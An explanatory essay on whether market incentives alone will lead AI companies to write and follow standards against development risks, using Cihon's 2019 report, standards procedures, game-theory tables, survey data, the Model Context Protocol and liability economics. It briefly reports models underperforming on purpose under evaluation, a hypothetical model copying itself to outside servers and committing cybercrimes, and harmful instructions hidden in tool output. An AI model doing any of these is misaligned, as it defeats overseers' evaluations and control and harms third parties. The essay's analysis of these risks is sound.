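# Will market incentives alone lead companies to write AI standards that reduce the risks of developing AI?

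## What is the claim, and what kinds of standards is it about?

A technical standard is a published rule or specification, usually voluntary, that guides behaviour and lets others judge it. Standards cover the dimensions of shipping containers, how laptops join Wi-Fi networks, and how companies manage their effects on the environment. Experts agree on standards in standards bodies. The three that matter most for artificial intelligence (AI) are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and the Standards Association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). IEEE began a series of AI standards in 2016, and ISO and IEC began joint work in 2017.

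In April 2019 Peter Cihon, a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford, was on the whole hopeful about standards in *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019). He thought that international standards could spread safe practices and help rival laboratories trust one another, and he urged AI researchers to join standards committees. But he did not expect this to happen by itself. Market incentives, he wrote, "will drive companies to participate in the development of product standards for AI", but "absent outside intervention, standards may not serve as a policy tool" against the risks of developing AI.

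The claim has three parts: that companies will help write standards, that the standards will cover the gravest risks, and that companies will follow them even when it is costly. Evidence for one part is only weak evidence for the others. For example, a company can send engineers to every meeting of a committee that only defines terms, or a committee can publish a demanding standard on how systems should fail safely that nobody adopts. A company might also follow a costly safety practice without sending anyone to a committee. Cihon is confident about participation ("will") and guarded about the other two parts ("may not"). In his executive summary, he focuses mainly on compliance, arguing that existing market forces do too little to make companies adopt standards for fundamental research and other "transaction-distant" practices, meaning those far from anything a customer buys or inspects.

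"Outside intervention" is a loose term that covers more than government action. Cihon lists regulators, the public at large and contracting companies among the outsiders who can supply a missing incentive, though contracting companies are customers and therefore part of the market. Elsewhere he names a concerted effort by the AI community as the remedy, and that community includes the companies themselves. If AI companies agreed on a serious safety standard without a law requiring it, a reader who takes "outside" to mean "government" would count that as evidence against Cihon's claim, while Cihon might count it as the effort he had asked for.

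### Who writes standards, and what consensus means

Cihon defines a standard broadly, as "a guide for behavior and for judging behavior", a definition he takes from the scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. Standards bodies use a much narrower one. *Standard*, published by Croatia's national standards body, HZN, reserves the word for a document that rests on consensus, has a recognised body's approval, and gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for people to use repeatedly.

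A formal standard satisfies the narrow definition. A de facto standard has no committee's approval, but the market has made it standard because so many people use it that others find it easiest to do the same. Cihon gives the QWERTY keyboard and Microsoft Windows as examples, and in AI the programming libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch. Companies also write rules for themselves, such as Microsoft's practice in 2019 of attaching a datasheet to a dataset to report its characteristics and possible biases. The boundaries between these kinds of standards are not strict. ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) explains that the joint committee of ISO and IEC on information technology has a special procedure for adopting specifications that industry consortia wrote. The distinctions still matter for testing the claim, because a company that publishes its own safety policy has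 written a standard in the broad sense, but no outside expert had to agree to the text, and the company can change it alone.

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, one for each country, and IEC has a similar structure of national committees. Their joint committee dates from 1987, and its subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. An ISO standard begins with a test of demand. According to ISO, the national bodies that participate in the relevant committee have three months to vote on a proposal. A simple majority must approve it, and at least five must actively support it and nominate experts. A working group of experts then drafts the text, acting as individuals rather than national delegates. After the committee comments on the draft, the whole membership votes on it twice. The draft passes each vote if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a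 quarter of all votes cast are against.

Under the directives that ISO and IEC share, consensus requires committees to resolve substantial objections but not to reach unanimity. Cihon observes that, in practice, small changes to the wording are often enough.

IEEE's working groups, by contrast, consist either of individuals, who take part on the basis of their own qualifications, or of entities such as companies, universities and government agencies, whose representatives may vote as instructed. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* open all meetings to interested parties and forbid any single interest to dominate. If one does, the default remedy is to count its votes as one. A draft needs at least 75% approval in a ballot, and even then the group must consider every negative vote that comes with a comment (IEEE 2023). The Standards Board must then approve the text by 75% of the voting members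 present.

These procedures guard fairly well against capture by one company but do less to ensure that anyone raises a neglected risk. ISO develops standards only where it sees a clear market requirement, and it describes the drafters as experts on loan from the sectors that asked for the standard and will use it. Standards bodies do admit consumer groups, academics and governments. But *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, identifies barriers to taking part, including membership fees, opaque procedures and drafts that outsiders usually cannot see. It adds that people with the right technical expertise mostly work in industry already. ISO and IEC have also agreed that their standards should meet the needs of all stakeholders "without seeking to establish, drive or motivate public policy", while Cihon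 wants to use standards as a policy tool. These positions are compatible only if someone other than the standards body sets the policy.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

No standards body can order a company to follow its standards. ISO does not check whether companies comply, and it leaves certification to others, even for its best-known management standards. Certification is a statement by an independent body that a product or organisation meets a standard. Some companies instead certify themselves by declaring their own compliance, and they risk trouble with a regulator if the declaration is false.

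A standard becomes binding when someone with power over the company requires it, most simply through a contract. Large companies demand that their suppliers follow particular standards, and a supplier that ignores them loses the business or breaches the agreement. Governments do the same when they buy. According to Cihon, a project manager at the US Department of Defense may cite a standard in the request for proposals, write it into the contract, and later use it to judge whether the contractor has performed. The manager may also strike out parts that do not fit the project, so a contract that cites a standard does not necessarily require all of it.

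The Ada Lovelace Institute compares three ways that law can give force to standards. The US standard for children's car seats is itself federal law. It is more than 18,000 words long and specifies details down to the temperature at which testers must wash the dummies' clothes. US workplace safety rules instead refer to standards from a private body, the American National Standards Institute. The European Union uses harmonised standards, which are voluntary, but a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law they support. Even without a statute, courts can give a standard legal weight if they treat it as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done.

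Trade rules also press governments to adopt international standards. Cihon writes that the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member states to use international standards where these exist and are effective and appropriate. ISO reads the agreement in much the same way for technical regulations. The summary in the WTO's *Technical barriers to trade* is softer, saying that the agreement "strongly encourages" members to base their measures on international standards. On either reading, the agreement has limited force. It does not oblige a country to regulate anything, it allows departures for urgent problems of safety or national security, and few disputes under it have been successfully resolved. It also covers only products and their related processes. Cihon concludes that the agreement, though one of the strongest international mechanisms, cannot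 spread standards for fundamental AI research and so does not address the risks that worry him most.

### Cihon's two-by-two table

Cihon sorts standards in two ways to predict which will spread unaided. One is by whether they apply to products or processes. A product standard covers what a product must be or do, or how to measure, test or label it. A process standard covers how an organisation works, for example how it manages quality, security or safety.

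The other question is about incentives, which depend on externalities, the harms or benefits to people other than the one who causes them. A telephone is worth more to its owner when it can reach many other telephones, so each manufacturer gains by following the standard that others follow. Cihon calls this a network standard. Companies may need an institution to settle on one, but they have little reason to abandon it afterwards. Pollution, by contrast, mostly harms people other than the polluter, and a business saves money by ignoring a pollution standard. Cihon calls a standard that limits such harm an enforced standard, because someone has to detect and punish violations or reward compliance.

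| | Product standard | Process standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Network** | Wi-Fi protocol (IEEE 802.11) | Quality management (ISO 9001) |
| **Enforced** | CE marking for products sold in the European Economic Area | Environmental management (ISO 14001) |

A company that builds a laptop with its own private wireless protocol mainly hurts itself, so nobody has to enforce Wi-Fi standards. Companies have a similar reason to follow ISO 9001, because buyers and suppliers in different countries can deal with each other more easily when they manage quality in a consistent way. Other standards are enforced. CE marking covers health, safety and environmental requirements, and national regulators penalise violations when problems arise. ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, relies on regular and intensive audits. A company pays for these audits, which can cost more than $100,000 per facility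 in total, and gains a better reputation in return, especially with environmental regulators. By 2017 there were more than 360,000 ISO 14001 certifications in 171 countries. Many companies therefore follow enforced standards, and they accept real costs when an outsider whose opinion matters to them rewards it. Cihon adds that ISO 14001 has clearly not solved the larger environmental problems.

The table is best read as sorting incentives, and some of its placements are debatable. Certification does not determine a standard's row, because companies also get certified under ISO 9001 as a signal to trading partners. Cihon puts the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 in the network row, arguing that it spreads good practice that companies want anyway. That is plausible, but a security failure also hurts people whose data the company holds, so the standard also limits an externality. In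 many standards, probably only some clauses pay for themselves. A company can then adopt the standard for those clauses and put little effort into the rest.

### Product risk and development risk

The risks in Cihon's report range from biased and socially harmful systems to threats to human existence. Both where a risk arises and how large it is matter to his claim.

Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants, and the software gives older applicants lower scores for no good reason. This is a product risk. An employer can compare the scores of different groups before buying, demand a certificate, or switch to a competitor. A product standard could help by specifying how to measure the difference between groups. The applicants are not the customers, so the market protects them imperfectly, but the sale at least gives the employer a chance to ask questions.

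Suppose the same company trains a much more capable model for its own researchers and lets the unfinished model run code on internal servers with weak controls. This is a development risk, a risk that comes from how a company researches, trains, tests and uses AI internally. The model might damage computers elsewhere, or thieves might copy it, before the company has offered it for sale. In the worst case, the result is a catastrophe, a harm too large for any company to pay for. There is no buyer to insist on a standard, and the people at risk may not know the model is being trained.

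The two kinds of risk are partly connected. Cihon suggests that product standards for security, explainability and safe failure could also reduce long-term risks, if their adoption draws funding away from opaque and unsafe methods. This benefit of ordinary commercial standards would depend on companies using broadly the same methods in the laboratory as in their products, and on the standards being strict enough to shift funding.

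Cihon's prediction for the hardest case follows from the table, because the further the object of a standard is from ordinary market transactions, the harder it is to give companies a reason to follow it. That case is an enforced process standard for safety in basic research and development, which is far from the customer and which companies would be tempted to break. He judges it "unlikely to develop without concerted effort from the AI community". The nearest precedents he finds are functional safety standards, which require an organisation to assess the risks of its operations and reduce them to a tolerable level. Car makers and nuclear regulators rely on these standards, but the standards do not apply directly to cutting-edge research. He finds no precedent for standards that would govern fundamental research.

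Competitive pressure is the main reason for the worry. According to Cihon's own summary, *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, laboratories may have incentives to race and to underinvest in safety. But the prediction can be tested whether or not that explanation is right. The clearest counterexample would be a safety standard for AI research that companies wrote together and followed at real expense, without pressure from a regulator, large customer or organised campaign.

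## Why would a company pay to help write a standard?

Any company can follow a published standard without having helped to write it. Helping is expensive, because engineers have to read drafts, attend meetings and argue about wording, often for years. A company could leave that work to its competitors and buy the finished document. Blind and Mangelsdorf (2016), in *Motives to standardize*, acknowledge this temptation to free-ride, but point out that companies that take part gain benefits that outsiders do not. Cihon's confidence that companies will take part depends on those private benefits being large enough. The benefits also affect what participating companies want in the standard.

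### Compatibility, and whose design wins

The simplest gain is a larger market. A company that makes a tool for AI systems can sell it to more people if the tool works with every vendor's system, and customers buy more readily when they know they can switch vendors later. Incompatible designs split the market. Europe and the United States used 3G mobile standards that did not work together. The industry eventually settled on one standard for 4G, LTE, and Cihon thought the resulting economies of scale might lead it to a single global standard for 5G from the start.

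A game shows why companies follow such standards and why they still fight over them. Suppose two vendors must each choose between protocol A, which is close to what the first already sells, and protocol B, which is close to what the second sells. The table gives their profits in millions of dollars, with the first vendor's profit first.

| | Second vendor uses A | Second vendor uses B |
|---|---|---|
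| **First vendor uses A** | 5, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **First vendor uses B** | 1, 1 | 3, 5 |

If both vendors use A, the first would lose 4 by switching to B alone and the second would lose 2, so neither switches. If both use B, the losses are reversed. Each matched outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither vendor can do better by changing only its own choice. When both use A, the second vendor would have preferred B, but no inspector or court has to make it keep using A, because switching alone would cut its profit from 3 to 1. Protocol A would then be a network standard in Cihon's sense.

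The vendors still disagree about which protocol to adopt, and each has $2 million at stake, the difference between $5 million and $3 million. Suppose the odds start even, and a good engineer on the committee would raise the first vendor's chance of getting A from 50% to 75%. The engineer is worth 0.25 × $2 million, or $500,000, and the vendor should send her if she costs less than that. The second vendor makes the same calculation. If both send equally persuasive engineers, the odds return to even and both have paid without improving their chances, but if only one had sent an engineer, the other's chance would have fallen to 25%.

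Even a vendor that expects to lose the argument has a reason to want a committee. If the two vendors must choose without talking to each other, the game has one equilibrium besides the two in which they choose the same protocol. In that equilibrium, each vendor picks its own favourite two times out of three. They then end up with different protocols five times out of nine, and each earns about 2.3 on average, which is less than the 3 earned by a vendor that loses in committee.

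Real committees have more members and less certain payoffs, and their members cannot openly cite profit as a reason for their proposals. Cihon notes that standards bodies generally require technical reasons for any change to a text. But several versions of a standard can be technically sound and favour different companies, so an engineer can honestly argue on technical grounds for the design her employer already sells.

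Patents add to what a company can gain or lose from a standard. If a standard includes a patented method, every manufacturer that follows the standard has to use that method and may owe the patent's owner a fee. Cihon cites a 2017 estimate that the US chip company Qualcomm owned about 15% of 5G patents and Chinese companies, led by Huawei, about 10%. The 5G standard uses a coding method that Huawei supported for the control signals between a phone and the network. Governments also take an interest in such choices. When a foreign company tried to buy Qualcomm, the US committee that reviews foreign investment objected partly because the purchase might leave China more influence over 5G standards. Cihon thought the gap between winners and losers might be larger in 5G than in AI, at least in the short term, so patents alone would probably influence AI companies less than the 5G example suggests.

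Even when no patent is involved, a company can lose heavily if the international standard describes a competitor's machine and the company has to redesign its own. Cihon's example is the US machine-tool industry, which did not try to influence the global standards for its products and then declined steeply under foreign competition. The German and Italian industries took part and stayed strong. This comparison is suggestive, but the three industries differed in many other ways, and a strong industry can more easily afford to send people to committees. Cihon's explanation of why absence hurts is more convincing. Trade rules press governments to base their regulations on international standards, so a company that loses the argument abroad may later face unfavorable rules at home too.

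### Suppliers, buyers and early information

Standards also make it cheaper to deal with suppliers. A large manufacturer that buys parts from hundreds of firms can write one requirement into all its contracts instead of negotiating each separately, and it can replace a supplier without redesigning the product. Standards for processes can also limit costs because, as Cihon observes, a standardised process need not add a cost with each new version of a product.

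For a supplier, the same contracts are a condition of making the sale. ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, is an example. A business that keeps its records with a cloud provider can hardly inspect the provider's data centres, and the provider does not want every customer to send its own auditors. With a certificate, one audit can satisfy many customers. Cihon counts nearly 40,000 certifications in 159 countries in 2017, and names Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Tencent among the cloud providers that had adopted ISO's data security standards. *Deutsches Normungspanel 2026* (Blind and Kromer, 2026), an annual survey of organisations that use standards in Germany, reports that ISO/IEC 27001 is still gaining importance, especially among larger organisations.

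This is evidence that companies follow a standard when buyers ask for it, not that they will help write one. But a company that expects customers to hold it to a standard has a reason to influence what the standard says. It can argue for requirements it already meets and against those that would be expensive to meet. Cihon mentions in passing that following a standard may also protect a company in lawsuits and lower its insurance premiums, which would give it another reason to influence the wording.

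Committee members also learn what a standard will require well before it is published, so they can adjust products in development sooner than other companies can. They hear competitors explain technical problems, sometimes in unrecorded conversations. A company may value this information even if it never wins an argument, and a small company with a modest research budget may value it most.

### Raising rivals' costs and forestalling regulation

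Some of the gains come at a competitor's expense. A company may support a requirement that is expensive for everyone but more expensive for others, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Suppose a draft standard demands a test that costs $1 million. A company with ten million customers pays 10 cents per customer, and a company with ten thousand pays $100. The larger company may gain overall despite the cost, because its competitor has to raise prices or leave the market. Blind and Mangelsdorf, citing the economists Salop and Scheffman, mention this as one reason firms in very competitive markets might take part in standardisation.

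A company may support a rule because it would restrict competitors. That motive is suspect, and critics have accused supporters of AI safety standards of having it, but the resulting rule can still be good. According to Cihon, US environmental regulation led the chemical company DuPont to lobby for a global agreement to ban ozone-depleting chemicals, so that its foreign competitors would face similar restrictions. The ban served the public interest, but it served DuPont's commercial interest only after a government had restricted the company. DuPont also lobbied for a binding agreement, not a voluntary standard.

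Companies also write standards to influence legislation. A company may hope that a voluntary standard will persuade a government that no law is necessary. If it expects a law anyway, it may want to supply the technical details so that the law is cheap to comply with. These motives can lead a company to support quite different standards. A standard meant to prevent a law has to look sufficient to legislators, which might mean including some demanding requirements. If the standard will instead fill in the details of a law, it has to meet that law's requirements, and the company will want it to do so cheaply.

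The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) makes the business case for standards, arguing that technical requirements peculiar to one country raise compliance costs and slow the adoption of AI. It recommends that governments refer to "market-driven standards" when they draft laws, cite them in procurement, or treat conformity with a standard as enough to satisfy a legal requirement. The Chamber represents companies that would benefit, so its paper is better evidence of what they want than of whether the public would gain. The paper also says that standards overlap partly because some participants use the drafting process to advance their own policy agendas. Cihon recommends that people worried about AI safety do something close to this, so companies that support AI standards for commercial reasons may not welcome them.

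### What German companies reported

Blind and Mangelsdorf asked companies about these motives in a 2008 survey of German manufacturers in electrical engineering and machinery. A little over 9% of the companies surveyed responded, 375 in all, and 71% of these had taken part in formal standardisation. The researchers analysed the answers of 268 participating companies, which rated twelve motives from −2 (low importance) to +2 (high importance).

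| Motive | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Make regulations friendly to industry | 1.18 |
| Get the company's own content into the standard | 0.82 |
| Prevent standards that conflict with its interests | 0.79 |
| Solve a technical problem of the industry | 0.77 |
| Gain a head start in knowledge | 0.70 |
| Prevent or anticipate regulation | 0.64 |
| Learn from undocumented committee discussions | 0.59 |
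| Reduce barriers to trade | 0.55 |
| Open up new markets | 0.54 |
| Be compatible with makers of complementary products | 0.49 |
| Keep track of other firms' technical knowledge | 0.35 |
| Solve the company's own technical problems | −0.06 |

Gaps of a few hundredths mean little in a sample of this size, but the first motive is clearly ahead. The companies rated preventing or anticipating regulation separately and placed it sixth, so they seem to have cared more about the content of regulations than about avoiding them. The ratings therefore do not quite support Blind and Mangelsdorf's description of the first motive as a wish to prevent mandatory regulation.

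The low rating for compatibility is surprising, since compatibility is the textbook reason for having network standards. The choice of industries may partly explain it, because a maker of heavy machinery probably depends less on other companies' products than a software company does. Companies may also take compatibility for granted and focus on what is still undecided. The second and third motives in the table are about whose design the standard will contain, which is also the issue in the choice between protocols A and B in the game above.

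The researchers also looked for company characteristics that predict which motives matter. Smaller companies and those that spent more on research gave more weight to gathering knowledge. Companies that faced strong competition, had launched products new to their market, or had a standards department gave more weight to influencing regulation. Blind and Mangelsdorf suggest that companies in competitive markets use regulation to reduce the pressure on them. That may be right, but the questionnaire did not ask about raising rivals' costs, and few companies would have admitted to it. The company characteristics explained less than a tenth of the variation in each group of motives.

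More recent German data fit this picture but don't really test it, because they measure the benefits that organisations see in standards, not their reasons for helping to write them. Blind and Kromer analysed 1,087 questionnaires from the survey that began in October 2025. Respondents credited formal standards with the strongest effects on legal certainty, access to markets and technical compatibility. Large organisations took part in European and international committees more often and more intensively than small ones. Only about 2% of respondents worked in information and communications, and the two German standards bodies that commission the survey also pay for it.

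The surveys support Cihon's prediction about participation, though companies interested in standards were probably more likely to answer. They give less support to the idea that market incentives alone are enough. The leading motive in 2008 was to influence regulation, which would make little sense in a country that had no regulation and expected none. European law gave these companies a particular reason to care about standards, because it sets broad safety requirements and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. Blind and Mangelsdorf consider this link between standards and regulation partly peculiar to Europe. At least in these industries, then, much of the apparent commercial incentive to write standards came from the state.

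### The Model Context Protocol

A later case comes from AI, and regulation played no visible part in it. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a connection to other software to look up an order or edit a file. Without a common protocol, developers have to write a separate connector for each combination of AI application and tool, so five applications and a hundred tools could require 500 connectors. A common protocol reduces that to 105 implementations, one for each application and each tool.

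Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), a year later there were more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, which are programs that offer a tool or a source of data through the protocol. The software kits for two programming languages were being downloaded more than 97 million times a month. These are the company's own figures, and downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly. Adoption by competitors is better evidence of the protocol's reach. The trade publication SD Times lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that had adopted MCP, so OpenAI, Google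 and Microsoft had all accepted a rival's design within about a year.

In the terms of the game, they settled on protocol A although another company had written it, probably because a growing number of tools already worked with MCP and an AI product that could not use them would have appealed less to customers. MCP was also open source, so writing the standard brought less advantage over following it than it can in mobile telephony, where patents bring in fees. Cihon had warned that market-driven standards may fail to spread because nobody adopts them early, but Anthropic could solve that problem by supporting MCP in its own products first.

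Competitors could still worry that Anthropic would later change the protocol to suit itself. In December 2025 the company donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. Anthropic set up the fund with OpenAI, which contributed AGENTS.md, and the payments company Block, which contributed goose (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). All three founders were therefore offering their own designs for common use, as one would expect from the second motive in the German survey.

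The Agentic AI Foundation also charges companies to take part. The trade site The Stack reports that eight companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, each paid $350,000, or $2.8 million in total, for "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". Anthropic says the maintainers of MCP will go on running the protocol as before, so the money does not directly buy votes on its wording. By April 2026 the foundation had announced 97 more members.

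MCP is therefore strong evidence for the first part of Cihon's claim, at least for product standards that companies follow for compatibility. Rival AI companies adopted it quickly and paid for a say in the body that looks after it. MCP is a standard in Cihon's broad sense, though it did not come from a formal standards body such as ISO.

Its first version was weaker on security, with no common method for a server to check whether the application contacting it had permission to do so. The project's maintainers added one in March 2025, based on OAuth, an existing web standard for granting access, and revised it that June. The November 2025 version added a feature for server identity. The maintainers had good commercial reasons for these changes, because a business is unlikely to connect its private records to an AI system without controlling who can read them. In this case, customers could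 see the risk and would bear much of the loss, so demand for the product brought demand for security.

The repairs help establish who may connect to what, but they cannot guarantee that a tool works as described or that a model will ignore a harmful instruction hidden in the tool's output. Companies that build on the protocol have to deal with those problems themselves, and how hard they try will depend partly on whether the damage falls on their own customers or on somebody else.

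## Why might the same incentives leave catastrophic risks out?

Customers gave the companies behind MCP a reason to fix its security, but most victims of a catastrophe that began inside a laboratory would never have been customers of the company responsible. AI companies might still agree on a standard to prevent such a catastrophe, since their owners and staff could be among the victims. But a company can want a standard and still gain by ignoring it, and for some risks the companies may not want one.

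### Two labs and a safety process

Suppose two AI labs are considering the same safety process, such as a set of checks before each large training run. The process costs a lab 3 units of money. Each lab that follows it makes an accident less likely, which reduces both labs' expected loss (the size of a loss multiplied by its chance) by 2. If both labs follow the process, each pays 3 and gains 4, for a net gain of 1. If neither follows it, each gets 0. If only one follows it, that lab pays 3 and gains 2, for a net loss of 1, while its rival gains 2 without paying anything.

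| | Second lab follows | Second lab does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First lab follows** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **First lab does not** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The first lab does better by not following the standard, whatever the second lab does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if the second lab follows, and 0 instead of −1 if the second lab does not. The second lab is in the same position, so neither follows, although both would be better off if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Cihon also uses to describe pollution standards. In the choice between protocols A and B, a vendor that abandoned the common protocol hurt itself, but here each lab would gain by ignoring the standard even after sincerely agreeing on its text.

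Cihon's solution is an institution that has some means of enforcement and offers "excludible benefits", which it can withhold from companies that do not comply. Suppose auditors certify any lab that really follows the process, and the certificate is worth 2 to the lab, perhaps because some customers insist on one.

| | Second lab follows | Second lab does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First lab follows** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
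| **First lab does not** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The first lab is now better off following the process whatever its rival does, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if the rival follows it and 1 instead of 0 if the rival does not. The certificate only has to be worth more than 1, the amount by which the cost of 3 exceeds the lab's own share of the benefit.

The audit has to be fairly good. A lab that only pretends to follow the process saves the 3, and if it fools the auditors with probability *f*, it gains an average of 2*f* from the certificate. Following the process honestly is worth 1 more than openly ignoring it, so it is better than pretending only if 2*f* is less than 1. If pretenders fool the auditors more than half the time, neither lab will do the checks, though both may be certified.

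So far the example has counted only gains and losses to the labs. Suppose that each lab's checks also spare the rest of the world 20. One lab's checks are then worth 24 in total, so society would want them even if they cost 10. But if both labs did the checks, each would pay 10 to gain 4, so neither would want a standard that required them, even if a perfect auditor could hold both labs to it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition that harms the public is a collective action problem for companies only if the result is also bad for the companies themselves. In the example, the labs have a common interest in any process that costs each of them less than 4. If the process costs each lab between 4 and 24, it would still benefit the world, but the labs would have no reason to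 put it in a standard.

### What a buyer can see, and what a buyer can change

A certificate benefits a lab only if somebody, most obviously its customers, rewards the lab for having it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the economics of when customers do this well. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and favours compulsory insurance, but this part of the paper draws on other people's research. It distinguishes product accidents, which hurt customers, from non-product accidents, which hurt third parties. If customers can recognise a dangerous product, they pay less for it or refuse to buy it, so the manufacturer has a reason to take care even without a lawsuit. If the victims are third parties, the manufacturer's reason to take care depends much more on the law. One of Trout's examples of a non-product accident is an AI model that copies itself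 to outside servers while its developer is still testing it, and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes can test it on old notes, count the mistakes, and ask for a certificate on data security. But it cannot easily find out who had access to the unfinished model, which checks the lab skipped to meet a deadline, or how the lab responded to a worrying internal test result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal evaluations, but much of this information remains undisclosed. Leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than anything they offer the public. Theoretical work reviewed by Trout suggests that the less customers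 can observe about a product's safety, the further the manufacturer's care tends to fall below the efficient level.

Disclosure would probably not solve the problem. Suppose the hospital learns that lab A is careless in its training runs and that lab B, which charges $100,000 a year more, is careful. Switching to B would protect the hospital's patients from bad summaries, but the hospital and its patients would face nearly the same danger of a catastrophe during one of A's training runs whichever lab it bought from. Switching would take away a tiny fraction of A's revenue and probably wouldn't change A's conduct. Each customer can therefore leave the expense of punishing A to the others, just as each lab could leave the safety process to its rival. A very large customer might be able to change A's behaviour by itself, but most customers are in the hospital's position.

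Market incentives for what Cihon calls transaction-distant practices are likely to be weak for two reasons. Buyers cannot easily see these practices, and an individual buyer has little reason to care about conduct whose effects they cannot escape by shopping elsewhere. Transparency addresses the first problem but does much less about the second.

The lab may not know how dangerous its model is either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current methods of evaluating what models can do and how they tend to behave as unreliable. Some tests do not measure the capability they are meant to measure, and in experiments some models have performed worse under evaluation than they could. Askell and colleagues point out that a company that is overconfident about its system may unintentionally invest too little in safety. These problems also make a standard harder to write. A committee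 can easily require that a laptop's radio stay within a certain frequency band, but it cannot set a similar pass mark for catastrophic risk if its experts do not know how to measure that risk. It may have to require instead that the company assess the risk and document the assessment, which a company can do well or badly.

### More harm than a company can pay for

The law can give a company a reason to protect people who are not its customers by making it pay for all the harm it causes, which turns the externality into an ordinary cost. But *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that this incentive is too weak when the harm is greater than the assets of whoever causes it. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can pay only $30,000, so the prospect of a larger judgment does not deter them any further. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets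 deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

The simplest case is a company that cares only about average outcomes. Let *x* be its spending on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, *L* the harm from an accident, and *y* the most the company can lose. Society wants to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, the cost of care plus the expected harm, but the company minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. When *y* is much smaller than *L*, the company gains much less than society does from each reduction in the chance of an accident, so it spends too little on care.

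The gap could be large for AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety measure costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of an accident that would do $10 trillion of harm by 0.1 percentage points. On average, the measure prevents $10 billion of harm (0.001 × $10 trillion), five times its cost. But suppose the company can lose at most $500 billion, including all the future profits its owners expect. The measure is then worth only $0.5 billion to the company (0.001 × $500 billion), a quarter of its cost. A company interested only in its own money would refuse the measure. The measure would pay for itself only if the company had at least $2 trillion to lose.

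The result depends partly on the kind of liability. Under strict liability, which the calculation above assumes, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than proper care, and Shavell finds the problem less severe in that case. Suppose the measure lowers the chance of an accident from 0.5% to 0.4%. Under strict liability, the company expects to lose $2.5 billion without the measure and $4 billion with it ($2 billion for the measure and $2 billion in remaining liability), so it refuses the measure. Under a negligence rule, taking the measure removes the liability, so the company takes it and loses $2 billion instead of an expected $2.5 billion. If the chance of an accident was only 0.3% to begin with, the company would expect to lose $1.5 billion without the measure, which is less than the measure costs, and would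 refuse it under either rule.

A negligence rule works like this only if courts know what proper care is, and they could learn this from a published standard. A company might then have a strong reason to follow a demanding standard for catastrophic risks if one existed, but companies on the committee writing it would also have a reason to keep it easy to meet.

Trout discusses two complications. The first is that money spent on safety may be money that a bankrupt company's victims would otherwise have received, which makes safety cheaper for the owners. This effect matters little when the chance of an accident is very low, so it doesn't help much with catastrophes. The second comes from the economists Evans and Gilpatric, who studied companies that want to survive. Such a company may take more care than is efficient if it mainly fears ruin from an accident, but it takes even less than Shavell's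 argument predicts if it mainly fears ruin from poor sales. An AI lab that will run out of money unless it releases a better model soon is closer to the company that fears poor sales.

Trout cites studies of environmental liability that found strong signs that limited assets affect behaviour. Nobody has an equivalent record of AI catastrophes to study, and the incentive to avoid them could be weaker still. Governments cannot credibly promise never to rescue an important industry, and a company that expects a rescue has less to fear. Limited assets also give a company less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses it would never have had to pay. Finally, the worst accidents might not leave the working courts and surviving claimants that liability requires.

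### Harm that comes late or seldom

A company may care little about a payment far in the future, even if it will have to pay in full. If it discounts future costs at 10% a year, a $10 billion payment due in twenty years counts for about $1.5 billion in today's decisions. The executives who make those decisions may also expect to leave before the payment is due. Askell and colleagues add that people not yet born cannot penalise a company now, either as customers or in court.

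When accidents are rare, customers and companies also have few chances to learn from them. Suppose a careful lab has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 2% chance. The careful lab has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the careless lab has about an 82% chance. A customer who sees a lab go ten years without a catastrophe learns almost nothing about which kind it is. Meanwhile, the careless lab has saved money every year, and its managers may have concluded that their precautions were adequate. If minor accidents happened every month, the difference between the labs would soon be obvious. Trout argues that managers are less able to stay overconfident when accidents are frequent and severe, and sees more potential for overconfidence about catastrophic risks.

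The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several of these difficulties as market failures. It says that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between companies' incentives and the amount of safety that would be best for society. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, come late or are hard to trace to their source. Many of the harms also fall on third parties. The report's example is a person whose intimate images someone has faked with AI, which is a serious harm but not a catastrophic one, so these market failures are not limited to catastrophic risks. Catastrophes differ from other harms because the company cannot pay for the damage and nobody can safely learn from a series of them.

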